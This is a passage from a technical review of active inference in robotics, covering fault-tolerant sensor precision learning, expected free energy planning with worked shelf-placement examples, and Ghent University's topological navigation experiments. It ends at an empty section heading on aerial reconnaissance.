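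They tested this on the simulated arm by freezing the first joint's encoder after eight seconds. With no response to the fault, the arm settled in a wrong position, between those indicated by the encoder and the camera. The root-mean-square error of that joint's estimate was 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees. Learning the precisions reduced it to 0.4 degrees, and the older method of detecting the fault and excluding the sensor to 0.14 degrees. The paper calls learning an order of magnitude worse than exclusion, which is true of the squared errors it reports, but in degrees the error is three times as large. Learning also needed no recorded data or threshold.

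The frozen encoder started with far less noise than the camera, so by the arithmetic above, learning might have given it more weight. The velocity readings and the prediction carried forward from the previous estimate probably supplied the evidence that the encoder was wrong. If the encoder had frozen while the joint was at rest, they would not have exposed the fault until the joint moved.

Continuous learning has two other drawbacks. It can make the estimate noisier, because each update uses only the latest reading, and Baioumy and colleagues found that small steps worked best. It also doesn't alert anyone to a fault. A robot that compensates for a broken encoder without reporting it keeps working near people with less redundancy than they think it has, and it may not be able to compensate for the next fault.

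Baioumy, Hartemink and colleagues (2022), in *Beta Residuals*, addressed both problems by keeping a whole distribution over each precision instead of a single value. They used a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/b. Each reading updates them as follows:

a → a + ½,  b → b + ½ε²

Suppose a is 5 and b is 0.05, so the expected precision is 100. One residual of 0.04 raises it only to 108, whereas the simple rule raises it to 625. But if the stuck encoder keeps producing that residual, the expected precision reaches 423 after 100 readings and continues to rise towards 625. Using a distribution therefore delays the error but doesn't prevent it. It can also delay the response to a real fault, because thousands of healthy readings outweigh a few bad ones unless the designer discounts old data.

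The parameter b accumulates squared errors, so it can serve as a fault signal, which the paper calls the beta residual. In a simulated car with two speed sensors, the researchers generated 1,000 faults and trained a simple classifier to turn b into a probability of a fault. They measured how often a randomly chosen faulty moment received a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, where guessing would score 0.5. The beta residual scored 0.907, a modest improvement on the ordinary residual's 0.873, and it still ranks about one pair in eleven wrongly. The classifier also needs labelled examples of faults, and real failures may not resemble simulated ones.

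Control improved more clearly. The researchers ran 900 simulations per method, covering frozen, drifting and corrupted sensors in nine scenarios. Precision learning tracked the desired speed significantly better than a controller without fault tolerance in eight of the nine. Precision learning also won five more comparisons than it lost against a conventional method that ignores a sensor when its residual crosses a threshold.

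An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response. *Resilient by Design* (2025) describes an agent for distributed computing that infers faults, compares possible repairs by expected free energy, and calls human operators for physical repairs. A robot could use the same sequence, with slowing down or stopping among its options.

### Learning what to expect of each sensor

Even when a sensor is working properly, the right precision for it may vary across the workspace. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points to earlier work on sensors that measure only the direction of a target, where the noise depends on the state.

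In *Sensory Precision Inference for Multimodal Arbitration under Uncertainty*, Mišić and Horii (2026) trained a neural network to predict how reliable each sense should be (its precision), given the current belief. Their model then refines the belief and the precisions together. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, each paired with artificial "sound" and "touch" data. As they added noise to one sense, its precision fell and the average precision of the others rose. The noise also disturbed the model's beliefs less than those of versions with fixed precisions or without the learned expectations.

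They also gave the model two senses from different samples and started one with a higher precision. With fixed, equal precisions, the result was close to chance. When the model could adjust the precisions, it settled more often on the sample whose sense had started with the higher precision, and it did so more often as the initial difference grew. The paper reports this as accuracy, but neither sample was the true one. The test shows that precision can steer a belief, as in the stuck-encoder example, but it does not show that the model can tell which sensor is broken. The data were also static, so no movement could expose a frozen reading.

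### Noise that persists, such as wind

Simple estimators assume *white noise*, in which the error at one instant does not help predict the error at the next. Wind does not fit this assumption, because a gust that pushes a drone now will probably still be pushing it a hundredth of a second later. Engineers call such noise *coloured*, and a standard Kalman filter is not optimal for it.

One remedy from the active inference literature is to use *generalised coordinates*, in which the estimator tracks a quantity together with its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on. Smooth noise has limited derivatives, so each derivative adds an equation that constrains the estimate. These extra equations would not help if the noise were white.

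Bos, Anil Meera and colleagues (2021), in *Free Energy Principle for State and Input Estimation of a Quadcopter*, tested this on a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 hovering in a laboratory with a blower to create wind. A PID controller held the drone in place while a motion capture system recorded its position and orientation. The wind raised the standard deviation of its roll angle from about 0.5 to 2.6 degrees. The researchers compared methods on four ten-second flights with wind and four without. In wind, the estimator with generalised coordinates estimated the roll rate more accurately than a Kalman filter and two methods designed for coloured noise. Its error fell steeply as the researchers added derivatives, up to the sixth, which supports their explanation of why it worked. When they used it to estimate one motor's input signal instead, it only matched a conventional observer.

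The estimator needed the precision and smoothness of the noise in advance. The researchers calculated the wind's precision separately for each flight and tuned the smoothness on a ninth flight, but a delivery drone meeting a new gust would have neither figure. The method also uses readings from slightly after the moment it estimates. At 120 readings a second, this delays each estimate by 25 milliseconds, which the researchers consider negligible, although a torque controller running at 1,000 cycles a second would complete 25 cycles in that time. The precision the estimator assigns to its estimates depends only on the model, not on the readings. If the wind became much stronger than assumed, the estimates would get worse while the stated precision stayed the same, so a safety system should not rely on that figure alone.

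*Free Energy Principle for the Noise Smoothness Estimation of Linear Systems* (2022) later removed one of these requirements by estimating the noise smoothness from the data, again using free energy. On data from 15 seconds of real flight in wind, its method estimated the drone's state better than the Kalman filter and the other methods.

### Inference that can stop early

All these methods take computing time, and a robot may have to act before the calculation finishes. De Vries proposes running the inference as *reactive message passing* on a *factor graph*, a network that represents the generative model. Each node is one factor of the joint probability, such as the likelihood of an encoder reading, and each edge is a variable. Nodes send messages along the edges, and each message summarises what one part of the graph implies about a variable.

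In the two-sensor example, the encoder's node sends a message with mean 0.30 and precision 100, and the camera's node sends one with mean 0.50 and precision 25. Multiplying the messages gives the belief, with mean 0.34 and precision 125. Message passing needs much less computation because each node uses only the messages from its neighbours. In de Vries's example of seven variables with ten possible values each, summing over every combination takes about a million operations, while message passing takes a few hundred.

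"Reactive" means that a node recalculates only when an incoming message changes, with no central schedule. De Vries argues that performance then degrades gracefully in three situations:

- When time runs out, the robot acts on its current beliefs. If the camera's message is late, the belief is 0.30 with precision 100, which is usable and correctly less certain.
- When data are missing, only the nearby part of the graph is affected at first, and the belief drifts back towards its prior.
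- When power is low, the nodes exchange fewer messages or use cheaper approximations, so accuracy falls gradually.

A conventional robot, by contrast, may have separate modules for perception, planning and control, each of which must meet its own deadline.

The two-sensor example is a favourable case for the argument, because one message from each sensor is enough to compute the answer. In a graph with loops, nodes may have to exchange messages many times, and a belief read before they finish can be wrong and too confident. De Vries acknowledges that the behaviour depends on the graph, the order of updates and the approximations. A missing reading is easier to handle than a false one. A frozen encoder keeps sending messages on time and at full precision, so the graph still needs a way to detect the fault. A belief that is available at the deadline may still be unsafe to act on, so the designer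 must decide how uncertain the robot may be before it has to slow down or stop.

De Vries's paper does not benchmark the approach against existing methods. Other work has begun to measure the approach's performance, but not its graceful degradation. *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (2025) compared an agent built on a factor graph with an adaptive model-predictive controller on a robot navigation task. In *A Hardware-oriented Approach for Efficient Bayesian Inference Computation and Deployment*, Pižurica, Risso and colleagues (2026) measured speed on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin AGX, a small computer of the kind used in robots. Across 770 randomly generated decision models, their versions of three message-passing algorithms typically ran 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the originals, and up to five times as fast, with identical outputs.

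Faster inference makes missed deadlines less likely, but Pižurica and colleagues did not test what happens when a deadline cuts the calculation short. Their speed-up also came from merging many small operations into large, regular blocks, because starting each one separately wastes time on a graphics processor. This is hard to combine with de Vries's design, in which each node updates on its own whenever a message arrives. De Vries suggests building hardware from repeated message-passing units, but on today's robot processors, the fastest way to run the inference may not be the easiest to interrupt.

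## Choosing actions by expected free energy

A robot that doesn't know whether a shelf is clear can either look first or put a cup down and find out. An active inference robot chooses between these options by comparing their expected free energy (EFE).

### What the score contains

For a policy π (a candidate sequence of actions), the expected free energy at one future step is

G(π) = −E[KL[q(s|o, π) || q(s|π)]] − E[ln p(o|C)]

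The averages run over the observations o that the robot predicts under the policy. In the first term, q(s|π) is the robot's belief about the hidden state before the observation, and q(s|o, π) is the belief it would hold afterward. The average divergence between the two is the *expected information gain*, or epistemic value. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. Settling a 50–50 question yields ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

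In the second term, C stands for the robot's preferences, and p(o|C) is the probability of an observation under those preferences. An outcome with a preferred probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69, and one with 0.1 has a penalty of 2.30. A policy therefore gets a low score, which is good, if the robot expects to learn a lot and to observe what it prefers. For a policy with several steps, the planner adds up each step's score.

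The same quantity has another common form. The expected information gain equals the entropy (the spread) of the predicted observations, minus the average entropy they would still have if the robot knew the state. Substituting this into the formula gives

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) || p(o|C)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

The first term, *risk*, is the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes. The second, *ambiguity*, is the entropy H of the readings when the state is known, which for a camera means its noise. Neither word has its everyday meaning. If an occupied shelf is certain to cause a collision, the collision adds no ambiguity.

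Some planners add a reward for *novelty*, which is information about the model itself, such as how often the camera is right. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* includes one such term for the observation table and another for the transition table. Other planners are special cases of the formula. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains that an agent without preferences only gathers information, and that an agent without the information term maximises expected utility, as in economics.

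### One pass through the planning loop

Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *pymdp*, describe a widely usable Python library for agents of this kind. The designer supplies four arrays. A and B are the POMDP's tables of observation and transition probabilities, C holds the preferences, and D holds the belief at the start. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It receives an observation and uses A to update its belief about the current state.
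2. For each policy, it predicts the future states with B and the resulting observations with A.
3. It calculates G for every predicted step and adds up the results.
4. It turns the scores into a probability for each policy.
5. It adds up the probabilities of the policies that begin with the same action, carries out one action, and starts again.

Step 3 is ordinary matrix arithmetic. The vector s holds the predicted state probabilities, so As holds the predicted observation probabilities. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) writes the risk as (As)·(ln As − ln C). The ambiguity is the average entropy of the columns of A, weighted by s.

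The main difficulty is that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. Four actions give 64 policies over three steps, as in the small maze of *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, and more than a million over ten. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* suggests abandoning a policy as soon as its score falls far behind the best one, but notes that this is not enough for long horizons. A robot can instead plan just a few steps ahead and replan after each action, but replanning cannot undo damage the robot has already caused.

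The loop is simplest if the agent knows which actions it has taken. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* compared ten agents that knew their past actions with ten that had to infer them from what they observed. Over 100 episodes in the maze, the first group reached the goal consistently from episode 33. The second group did so from episode 36 and made a few more mistakes. Robots usually record their commands, but their motors do not always do what was commanded.

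### Looking or bumping

Suppose the shelf is clear or occupied with equal probability. The robot can place the cup blindly, and will then either succeed or collide, or it can look with a perfect camera. Either action reveals the state, so either gains 0.693 nats. The designer prefers all camera outcomes equally, which adds the same constant to every score, so it can be left out. For contact, the preferred probabilities are 0.5 for a successful placement, 0.4 for no contact and 0.1 for a collision. The scores are

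Place blindly: G = −0.693 − (½ ln 0.5 + ½ ln 0.1) = −0.693 + 1.498 = 0.805

Look: G = −0.693 − ln 0.4 = −0.693 + 0.916 = 0.223

Looking wins. Now change the preferences to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The table also includes waiting without looking, which teaches the robot nothing.

| Preference for success, no contact, collision | Place blindly | Look | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.805 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
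| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.916 | 1.609 |

With the new preferences, the robot chooses a blind placement and finds out what is on the shelf by whether it hits something. Success is three times as preferred as a collision, but no contact is now only as preferred as a collision, so the robot favors the blind placement for its even chance of success. The information gain doesn't prevent this, because it measures only how much the robot learns, which is the same whether the robot takes a picture or breaks a glass.

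Information gain can even cause the collision. With the first preferences and a failed camera, waiting scores 0.916 and placing blindly scores 1.498 on preferences alone. Lower is better, so the robot would wait. Subtracting the information gain lowers the score for placing blindly to 0.805, and the robot places blindly instead.

A poor camera has the same effect. If it is right only 70% of the time, a look gains 0.08 nats and scores 0.83, slightly worse than a blind placement. The robot may have detected the fault and weighted the camera correctly, and that correct weighting makes touching the shelf more attractive. Changing the preferences can reverse the ranking in any one case, but only a hard limit on collisions rules out touching the shelf.

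### Turning scores into actions

The planner converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

Q(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all policies. The number γ is also called a precision, but it measures confidence in the ranking of policies rather than in a sensor. A high γ concentrates the probability on the best policy.

When the robot can only look or place the cup, and samples its actions at a precision of 1, it still places the cup blindly 36% of the time under the first preferences. At a precision of 10, this falls to about 0.3%. Under the second preferences, the same increase in precision raises the rate from 63% to 99.6%. Higher precision makes the robot more consistent, but whether that makes it safer depends on which action scores best.

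Sampling an action from the probabilities is optional. The pymdp library can do it, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* has the agent take the most probable action, and de Vries leaves the choice to the actuator's specification. Taking the most probable action makes a robot near people easier to test, because the same belief always leads to the same movement.

### Plans that can react

The one-step scores leave out the main practical reason for looking, which is to help the robot choose its next action. Over two steps, the fixed sequence "look, then place" puts the cup down even if the camera shows that the shelf is occupied, so with the first preferences it scores 0.223 + 1.498 = 1.72. A branching plan, "look, then place if the shelf is clear and wait if it isn't", scores 0.223 + (½ × 0.693 + ½ × 0.916) = 1.03. A planner that compares only fixed sequences cannot represent the branch,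 so it undervalues looking.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) measured this effect in the Reactivity Maze, a small simulated world. The agent could take a guaranteed reward of 0.33 or try one of two locations, where the right choice earned a reward of 1 and the wrong one a penalty of 1. A cue revealed the right location, but visiting the cue took time, and the action needed afterwards depended on where the agent ended up.

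Over 200 episodes, a standard EFE planner that scored fixed sequences of actions visited the cue 66% of the time and reached the right location 61% of the time. The researchers' own method, which infers a suitable action for every state (a policy, in robot learning), did both in every episode. The method of *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), which searches a tree of possible future beliefs, always visited the cue and reached the right location in 94% of episodes. So a robot with the right objective can still look for information too rarely because of how it searches for a plan.

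### Where the formula comes from

Advocates of active inference often present expected free energy (EFE) as a consequence of the free energy principle. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and must therefore choose the policies with the lowest future free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the premise but show that EFE doesn't follow from it.

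They extend variational free energy to the future in what they consider the most natural way:

FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Here p̃ is the generative model, biased towards the preferences. The FEF uses the belief after the observation, whereas EFE uses q(s|π), the belief before it. EFE equals the FEF minus the information gain, so the drive to explore is "present by construction". Millidge and colleagues also argue that the FEF discourages exploration, because one way of expanding it includes the information gain as a penalty.

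In the shelf example, with exact inference and preferences over observations, the FEF reduces to the preference term. Looking and waiting both score 0.916, so the robot has no reason to look unless it plans a further step. The FEF does not actively discourage looking here, but the result still supports the main point because the FEF does not reward learning for its own sake.

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing EFE with the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This keeps the information gain and gives it a clearer origin. But the new objective equals EFE without the ambiguity term. A camera that returned "clear" and "occupied" at random would therefore score 0.223, the same as a perfect one, because random pictures match flat preferences equally well.

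The more recent answer keeps variational free energy as the objective and changes the model. Nuijten and colleagues add *epistemic priors* to the agent's predictions and preferences. In the simpler version that de Vries uses, which leaves out novelty, they are

p̃(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s|π)]),  p̃(s) ∝ exp(−H[q(o|s)])

The first favours policies that keep many future states possible, and the second favours states with predictable readings. Variational free energy includes the negative logarithm of every factor in the model. The prior over policies and the preferences, which here apply to states, therefore add up to the risk, while the prior over states supplies the ambiguity. The result, up to a constant, is

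F = E_q[ln q(π) + G(π) + K(π) + P(π)]

K(π) is a complexity penalty on predictions that depart from the learned model, and P(π) penalizes policies that were improbable to begin with. Minimizing F gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G − K − P), which is the softmax rule with two extra terms.

De Vries overstates the case in concluding that choosing policies by EFE "does not introduce a new principle". Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors to make the free energy decompose in this way. These priors also depend on q, the belief the agent is still calculating, whereas ordinary priors are fixed before inference begins. The agent therefore has to find a belief that agrees with priors derived from that same belief. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the original proof gave no algorithm for this, and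 supplies one.

The derivation is useful to engineers because it shows that planning and perception can run on the same inference software, but it doesn't establish that minimising free energy requires an agent to seek information. The designer still adds that drive, now through a prior, so the point made by Millidge and colleagues still holds.

The priors change behaviour. In a T-shaped maze where a cue revealed which arm held the reward, agents with the priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always chose the correct arm. Agents without them never visited the cue and chose correctly about half the time. In a larger task, which involved finding a key and unlocking a door, the success rate was 89% with or without the priors, because the key and the door came into view along the way. The agent with the priors averaged about 31 steps, compared with 27 for the best agent without them.

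A follow-up, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), found that the priors were not sufficient for proper planning. It rewrote them as explicit entropy terms and showed that the objective needs one more, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had derived in 2024. The extra term prevents *optimistic inference*, in which an agent infers its actions by assuming that it reached its goal, and so may also assume good luck. For example, a robot may assume that a shelf will be clear because it wants to put a cup there, which is dangerous near people. With the extra term, the agent plans for the outcomes it can expect from its actions.

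The researchers tested the complete objective in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes in each. In RockSample, an agent could check three rocks from a distance, collect them, or leave at once for a reward of 1. The complete method collected 98.7% of the good rocks and earned 4.01 on average, while all four alternatives left at once. In Wumpus World, where the agent must find gold among hidden dangers, the complete method succeeded in 40.7% of episodes and the best alternative in 24.0%.

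The alternatives did badly in RockSample because none of them assigned value to what a check would reveal about a rock. The experiment doesn't include planners that compute how future readings would change their beliefs and plans. Such planners can account for the value of a check without a special term. The method also isn't guaranteed to converge, and the researchers had to adjust a damping parameter by hand for each world.

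*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (October 2026) applies the entropy terms to learning. It holds one belief fixed while calculating the information gain, because otherwise the agent could improve its score by overestimating how informative observations are.

### The dark room

An old objection to the free energy principle is that an agent minimising surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising. A robot could similarly avoid surprise by covering its camera and switching off its motors.

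Defenders reply, first, that surprise depends on the model. In an example from Heins and colleagues, a model assigns a high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees, so an animal growing cold in the dark would find its readings improbable. Idling similarly scores worse for a robot that prefers successful placements. Second, they reply that EFE rewards information, which a dark room doesn't provide. In the shelf example, looking scores better than waiting by 0.693 nats, exactly the amount of information it gains.

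The second reply defends EFE better than it defends the principle, since the information term was added later. The reply also depends on which version of the formula the robot uses. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* gives switching on a light as an example of reducing ambiguity. The example works if darkness makes the image noisy. But a covered camera gives a black image whatever is on the shelf, and a reading that never varies has no ambiguity to reduce.

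The risk term makes up for this only when the preferences apply to observations, because a constant black picture is a poor match for flat preferences over pictures. In several of these papers, the preferences apply to hidden states instead. Looking at the shelf doesn't change what is on it, so the risk is the same whether or not the camera is covered, and the ambiguity is zero either way. The paper moves between the two versions by assuming that the difference is small, but here that difference is the whole reason to look. Nuijten and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the unknown fact as a parameter of the model, so that the novelty term rewards learning it.

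The stillness of the dark room can be useful for safety, because standing still is often the best thing a robot can do when a person comes close. A reward for information gives the robot a reason to move. A designer can restore the stillness with a strong preference for no contact, but may then get a robot that does no work. If the preferences are 0.05 for success, 0.9 for no contact and 0.05 for a collision, placing the cup has an expected free energy of 3.00 even on a shelf the robot knows is clear, while waiting has 0.11, so the robot waits.

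### Compared with exploration bonuses

Reinforcement learning has long used *exploration bonuses*, which are extra rewards for trying unfamiliar things. If the reward for an observation is ln p(o|C), and the bonus is the expected information gain multiplied by a weight β, the agent maximises

E[ln p(o|C)] + β × (expected information gain)

With β = 1 this is −G(π), so the two agents would rank every policy the same way. Millidge and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers have regularly proposed an information gain bonus, usually as an ad hoc addition, whereas the EFE formula already contains it. Their analysis weakens this contrast, since it shows that one can obtain EFE by the same kind of addition.

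The designer effectively still sets the weight by choosing how sharp the preferences are, even though EFE appears to fix it at 1. Squaring the preferences 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. This keeps the outcomes in the same order but makes information count for less relative to a collision. With the camera broken, waiting now scores 0.97 and placing blindly 1.44, so the robot waits instead of bumping into the shelf as it did with the original preferences.

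The choice of exploration bonus matters more than whether the framework is called active inference. A bonus that rewards prediction error could keep a robot watching a flickering lamp indefinitely, because the robot can never predict the next flicker. Expected information gain avoids this problem when the robot's model is right, because the model then implies that random flicker reveals nothing about the hidden state. Any planner that maintains a belief about hidden states can use expected information gain.

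A planner may not need a bonus for information to choose to look first. In the two-step problem with the original preferences and no such bonus, looking and then acting on the picture has an expected penalty of 0.916 + 0.805 = 1.72. The best plan without looking is to wait twice, which has an expected penalty of 1.83. An ordinary planner therefore looks first if it can make its second action depend on the picture, because the picture helps it place the cup.

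However, looking is worth only 0.11 to the task, while the information term values it at 0.693, about six times as much. The term would be just as large for settling any other 50–50 question, including one with no bearing on the cup. There is a case for this excess, because calculating the exact value of information takes too much computation in most real problems, and what a robot learns now may be useful beyond the few steps it can plan. The same excess made a blind placement more attractive than waiting when the camera failed.

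## Mapping and navigating unknown places

The robot at the shelf already had a model of its problem and only needed to choose an action. A robot entering an unfamiliar warehouse has to build its model while using it. It needs a map to work out where it is, but can't extend the map without knowing its location.

Much of the active inference work on this problem comes from Ghent University. *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2020) used neural networks as the generative model of a camera-equipped mobile robot. The team believed this was the first real-world navigation task for active inference. *Robot navigation as hierarchical active inference* (2021), by Catal, Verbelen and colleagues, added a second level. Neural networks compressed camera images into a learned (latent) state, and a graph of the places visited served as the map. Such networks need training before the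 robot sets out. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) also uses learned models.

The Ghent group has since dropped the training. It described the new system in two August 2025 papers, *Bio-Inspired Topological Autonomous Navigation with Active Inference in Robotics* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and colleagues, 2025) and *Navigation and Exploration with Active Inference* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2025). A longer paper, *Online Structure Learning and Planning for Autonomous Robot Navigation using Active Inference* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and colleagues, 2025), followed in October 2025 and was revised in April 2026.

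### From panoramas to a map

The robot moves a short distance at a time. At each stop it captures a 360-degree panorama and compares it with every panorama in its memory, using a standard measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure. The October version requires a similarity of 65% for a match, so a panorama that is at most 42% similar to any in memory counts as a new view.

A view alone can't settle where the robot is, because two aisles may look the same, and one aisle may look different once somebody turns off a light. The model therefore has two hidden states, the place (a node in the graph) and the position (coordinates in metres). For each step it multiplies two probabilities:

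p(panorama | new place) × p(new place, new position | old place, old position, last action)

If two aisles look alike, the robot uses the distance it has travelled to tell them apart. If the view is unfamiliar but the movement makes sense, the robot keeps its belief about where it is and stores the new panorama as another picture of the same place. If neither the view nor the movement makes sense, it stops updating the map and searches for a series of familiar views.

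Storing extra pictures helps with changes in lighting, but it can also entrench a mistake. In an example from the October paper, a robot tries to advance 1 m, slips and advances 2 m, then comes back 1 m. It believes it is at its starting point, which is a metre away. If it gives its estimate of its motion more weight than the unfamiliar view, it stores that view under the starting point, and it will mistake this spot for the starting point the next time too.

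Many earlier models added a place only after the robot had been there, so a doorway seen in passing left no trace. The Ghent system also adds hypothetical places. Where the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) shows free space, the system compares the free energy of the map with and without a new node:

ΔF = F(expanded map) − F(current map)

The robot adds a hypothetical place to its map as a new node if doing so lowers free energy (ΔF is negative). A probable collision counts against the new node, and the user sets a minimum spacing between nodes, such as 0.5 m in a small maze or 2 m in a large warehouse. Because the robot doesn't know what it would see at a hypothetical place, going there should provide information, so the planner rates the trip favourably when it calculates expected free energy.

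At each step the robot can take one of twelve headings or stay put, so there are about 138 billion possible sequences of ten moves. The robot samples them with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates some sequences and concentrates on the branches that have scored well so far. The October version runs 30 simulations before each move. The score includes a penalty for expected collisions, but other terms can outweigh that penalty, as in the shelf example.

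Conventional software, either the widely used open-source navigation package Nav2 or a simpler controller, drives the robot to the chosen node and steers around obstacles on the way. The active inference planner is too slow for that job. On a small Jetson Orin Nano computer, it took almost 7 seconds to consider 50 states, and each additional state added about 0.18 seconds. If a person steps into the aisle, their safety depends on the conventional software, whose obstacle avoidance de Tinguy and colleagues did not test.

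### When an obstacle moves, or the lidar misses it

For each link between two places, the robot keeps a *pseudo-count*, a running score that it converts into the probability of getting through. It updates the count B as follows:

B → B + λqB

Here q is the strength of the robot's belief that it started at one place and should arrive at the other. The step λ depends on what happened:

| | Robot got through | Robot was blocked | Sensors predict a clear path | Sensors predict a blockage |
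|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward link | +7 | −7 | +5 | −5 |
| Reverse link | +5 | −5 | +3 | −3 |

If q is 0.1, a blockage that the robot runs into cuts the forward count by 70%, while one that it only predicts cuts it by 50%. (With q close to 1, the formula would make the count negative, so a working program needs a lower limit.)

de Tinguy and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated 36 m² warehouse by moving a box onto a place that the robot had already visited. Over the next 20 steps, the robot failed to reach that place and the links to it weakened. A new node appeared where the box had been, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The covered place did end up with the wrong label, which the robot couldn't correct without going there.

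de Tinguy and colleagues tested the same ability in a simulated maze modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats, which had three routes to a reward. When the researchers blocked the shorter routes, ten simulated agents tended to switch to the best remaining one, even though the researchers kept returning them to the start without warning. The agents could detect a blockage only from the adjacent room.

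A physical robot may not detect an obstacle before hitting it. A flat lidar scans a single horizontal plane, so it can miss a forklift's prongs or the curved base of a chair, and it could also miss an outstretched foot. The map then shows a clear path, the robot drives into the object, and the failed movement lowers the count. Lowering the count is a sensible way to recover from hitting a box, but it doesn't protect whatever the robot hits first. The correction may also be temporary. With q at 0.1, a collision reduces a count of 1 to 0.3, and three later false reports of a clear path would bring it back to about 1.

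The robot also has to detect its own failures. In a real warehouse, the lidar gave wrong distances for white walls. The robot drove into them and its wheels kept spinning, so its odometry (the position estimate from wheel motion) recorded progress. The planner received no failure signal, so people had to send one by hand and push the robot away. By the rule above, such false progress could count as a successful passage. As with the frozen encoder, the robot needed independent evidence, perhaps from a bumper switch.

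### Is it comparable to other explorers?

The August papers describe the system's exploration as comparable to, or better than, that of established methods. The tests used simulated warehouses of 36, 80 and 280 m² and a simulated home of 156 m². In the largest warehouse, each method started from five different points. There were three rivals:

- Frontiers, a classic method, heads for the boundary between explored and unexplored space.
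- FAEL builds on the same idea with a 3D map and a graph for planning routes.
- GBPlanner is an improved version of the planner that won the 2021 DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots exploring underground.

The October paper gives fuller results. Efficiency here is the floor area covered per metre travelled, and the intervention counts are totals across the four simulated sites.

| Method | Sensors | Efficiency, 280 m² warehouse | Efficiency, home | Interventions |
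|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent system | One 2D lidar, one camera | 4.02 | 4.89 | 3 |
| FAEL | One 3D lidar | 4.65 | 5.23 | 15 |
| GBPlanner | Two 3D lidars, three cameras | 1.13 | 3.70 | 9 |
| Frontiers | One 2D lidar, one camera | 0.60 | 2.18 | 10 |
| Human driver | | 4.25 | 4.02 | |

It is fair to call the distances travelled in simulation "comparable". FAEL was more efficient at both sites, but the differences are small next to the variation between runs, and the Ghent system used cheaper sensors. The Ghent system easily beat GBPlanner, but GBPlanner was designed for tunnels. GBPlanner's result also seems sensitive to the set-up or to how it was measured. In August, de Tinguy and colleagues reported that both GBPlanner and their own system covered the large warehouse in about 100 m, whereas an efficiency of 1.13 implies nearly 250 m.

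The comparison leaves out time, including the seconds the Ghent robot spends planning and taking panoramas. The efficiency figures also cover only successful runs. The Ghent system was more reliable than FAEL and nearly as reliable as GBPlanner. At the simulated sites, between 71% and 100% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 45% to 83% for FAEL and 83% to 100% for GBPlanner.

The low number of interventions is encouraging, but it doesn't include every collision. A robot that bumps into a chair, gives up on that route and carries on needs no intervention. In the August tests, the Ghent robot needed help only when it was physically stuck, for example with its wheels off the ground after hitting an obstacle. The rivals also needed help because they kept trying to drive through obstacles they hadn't accounted for.

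### Trials in real buildings

The real-world test in the August papers took place in a maze of only 5 m². Reflections sometimes made the lidar register free space that wasn't there, and the robot removed the resulting links from its map after trying to use them. de Tinguy and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed to test the system in a larger real warehouse.

They did so in the October paper, along with a 20 m² bedroom and a sandy 325 m² parking lot. FAEL and GBPlanner needed sensors the real robot lacked, so Frontiers was the only baseline.

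| Site | Successful attempts, Ghent | Successful attempts, Frontiers | Interventions, Ghent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, 20 m² | 60% | 9% | 4 |
| Warehouse, 185 m² | 63% | 45% | 7 |
| Parking lot, 325 m² | 75% | 0% | 2 |

Frontiers needed 14 interventions in the warehouse. It failed almost completely on carpet and sand, where slipping wheels ruined its map. The Ghent system did better because it only needs to recognise places, not keep an accurate floor plan. But it still succeeded much less often than in simulation, even though the researchers could pause a run to fix a loose wheel or restart the lidar without counting it as a failure.

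In the warehouse, the Ghent robot covered 2.68 m² per metre, compared with 2.11 for Frontiers and 4.89 for a human driver who already knew the building. The robot was 55% as efficient as the human there and 56% as efficient in the parking lot. The paper's summary figures, 74% to 90% of human performance, are higher because they average in the simulated sites. The evidence from real buildings shows only that the system outperforms a simple method.

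Motion-capture cameras in the warehouse also measured the error in the robot's belief about its position. The root-mean-square error was 1.83 m, slightly more than the 1.65 m of the raw odometry that the belief overrides. The robot can still function with this error because it looks for a view rather than a coordinate, but a safety rule that relies on coordinates, such as "stay out of the loading bay", would be unreliable.

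Given its starting position and a photograph of the goal, the robot successfully returned to places it had seen in 15 of 17 real trials. In one failure it mistook its location and ended up with a wall between it and the goal, and in the other its wheels got stuck in sand. A designer still has to balance exploration against goal-seeking, although de Tinguy and colleagues present both as products of a single objective. They gave the goal a weight of 10 in these trials, while in the August tests they used a weight of 5 and switched exploration off.

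None of these trials tested how the robot behaves around people or moving vehicles. In the parking lot, the researchers paused the robot whenever a car moved, and the intervention count excludes the times they moved the robot out of a car's way.

### Reconnaissance from the air

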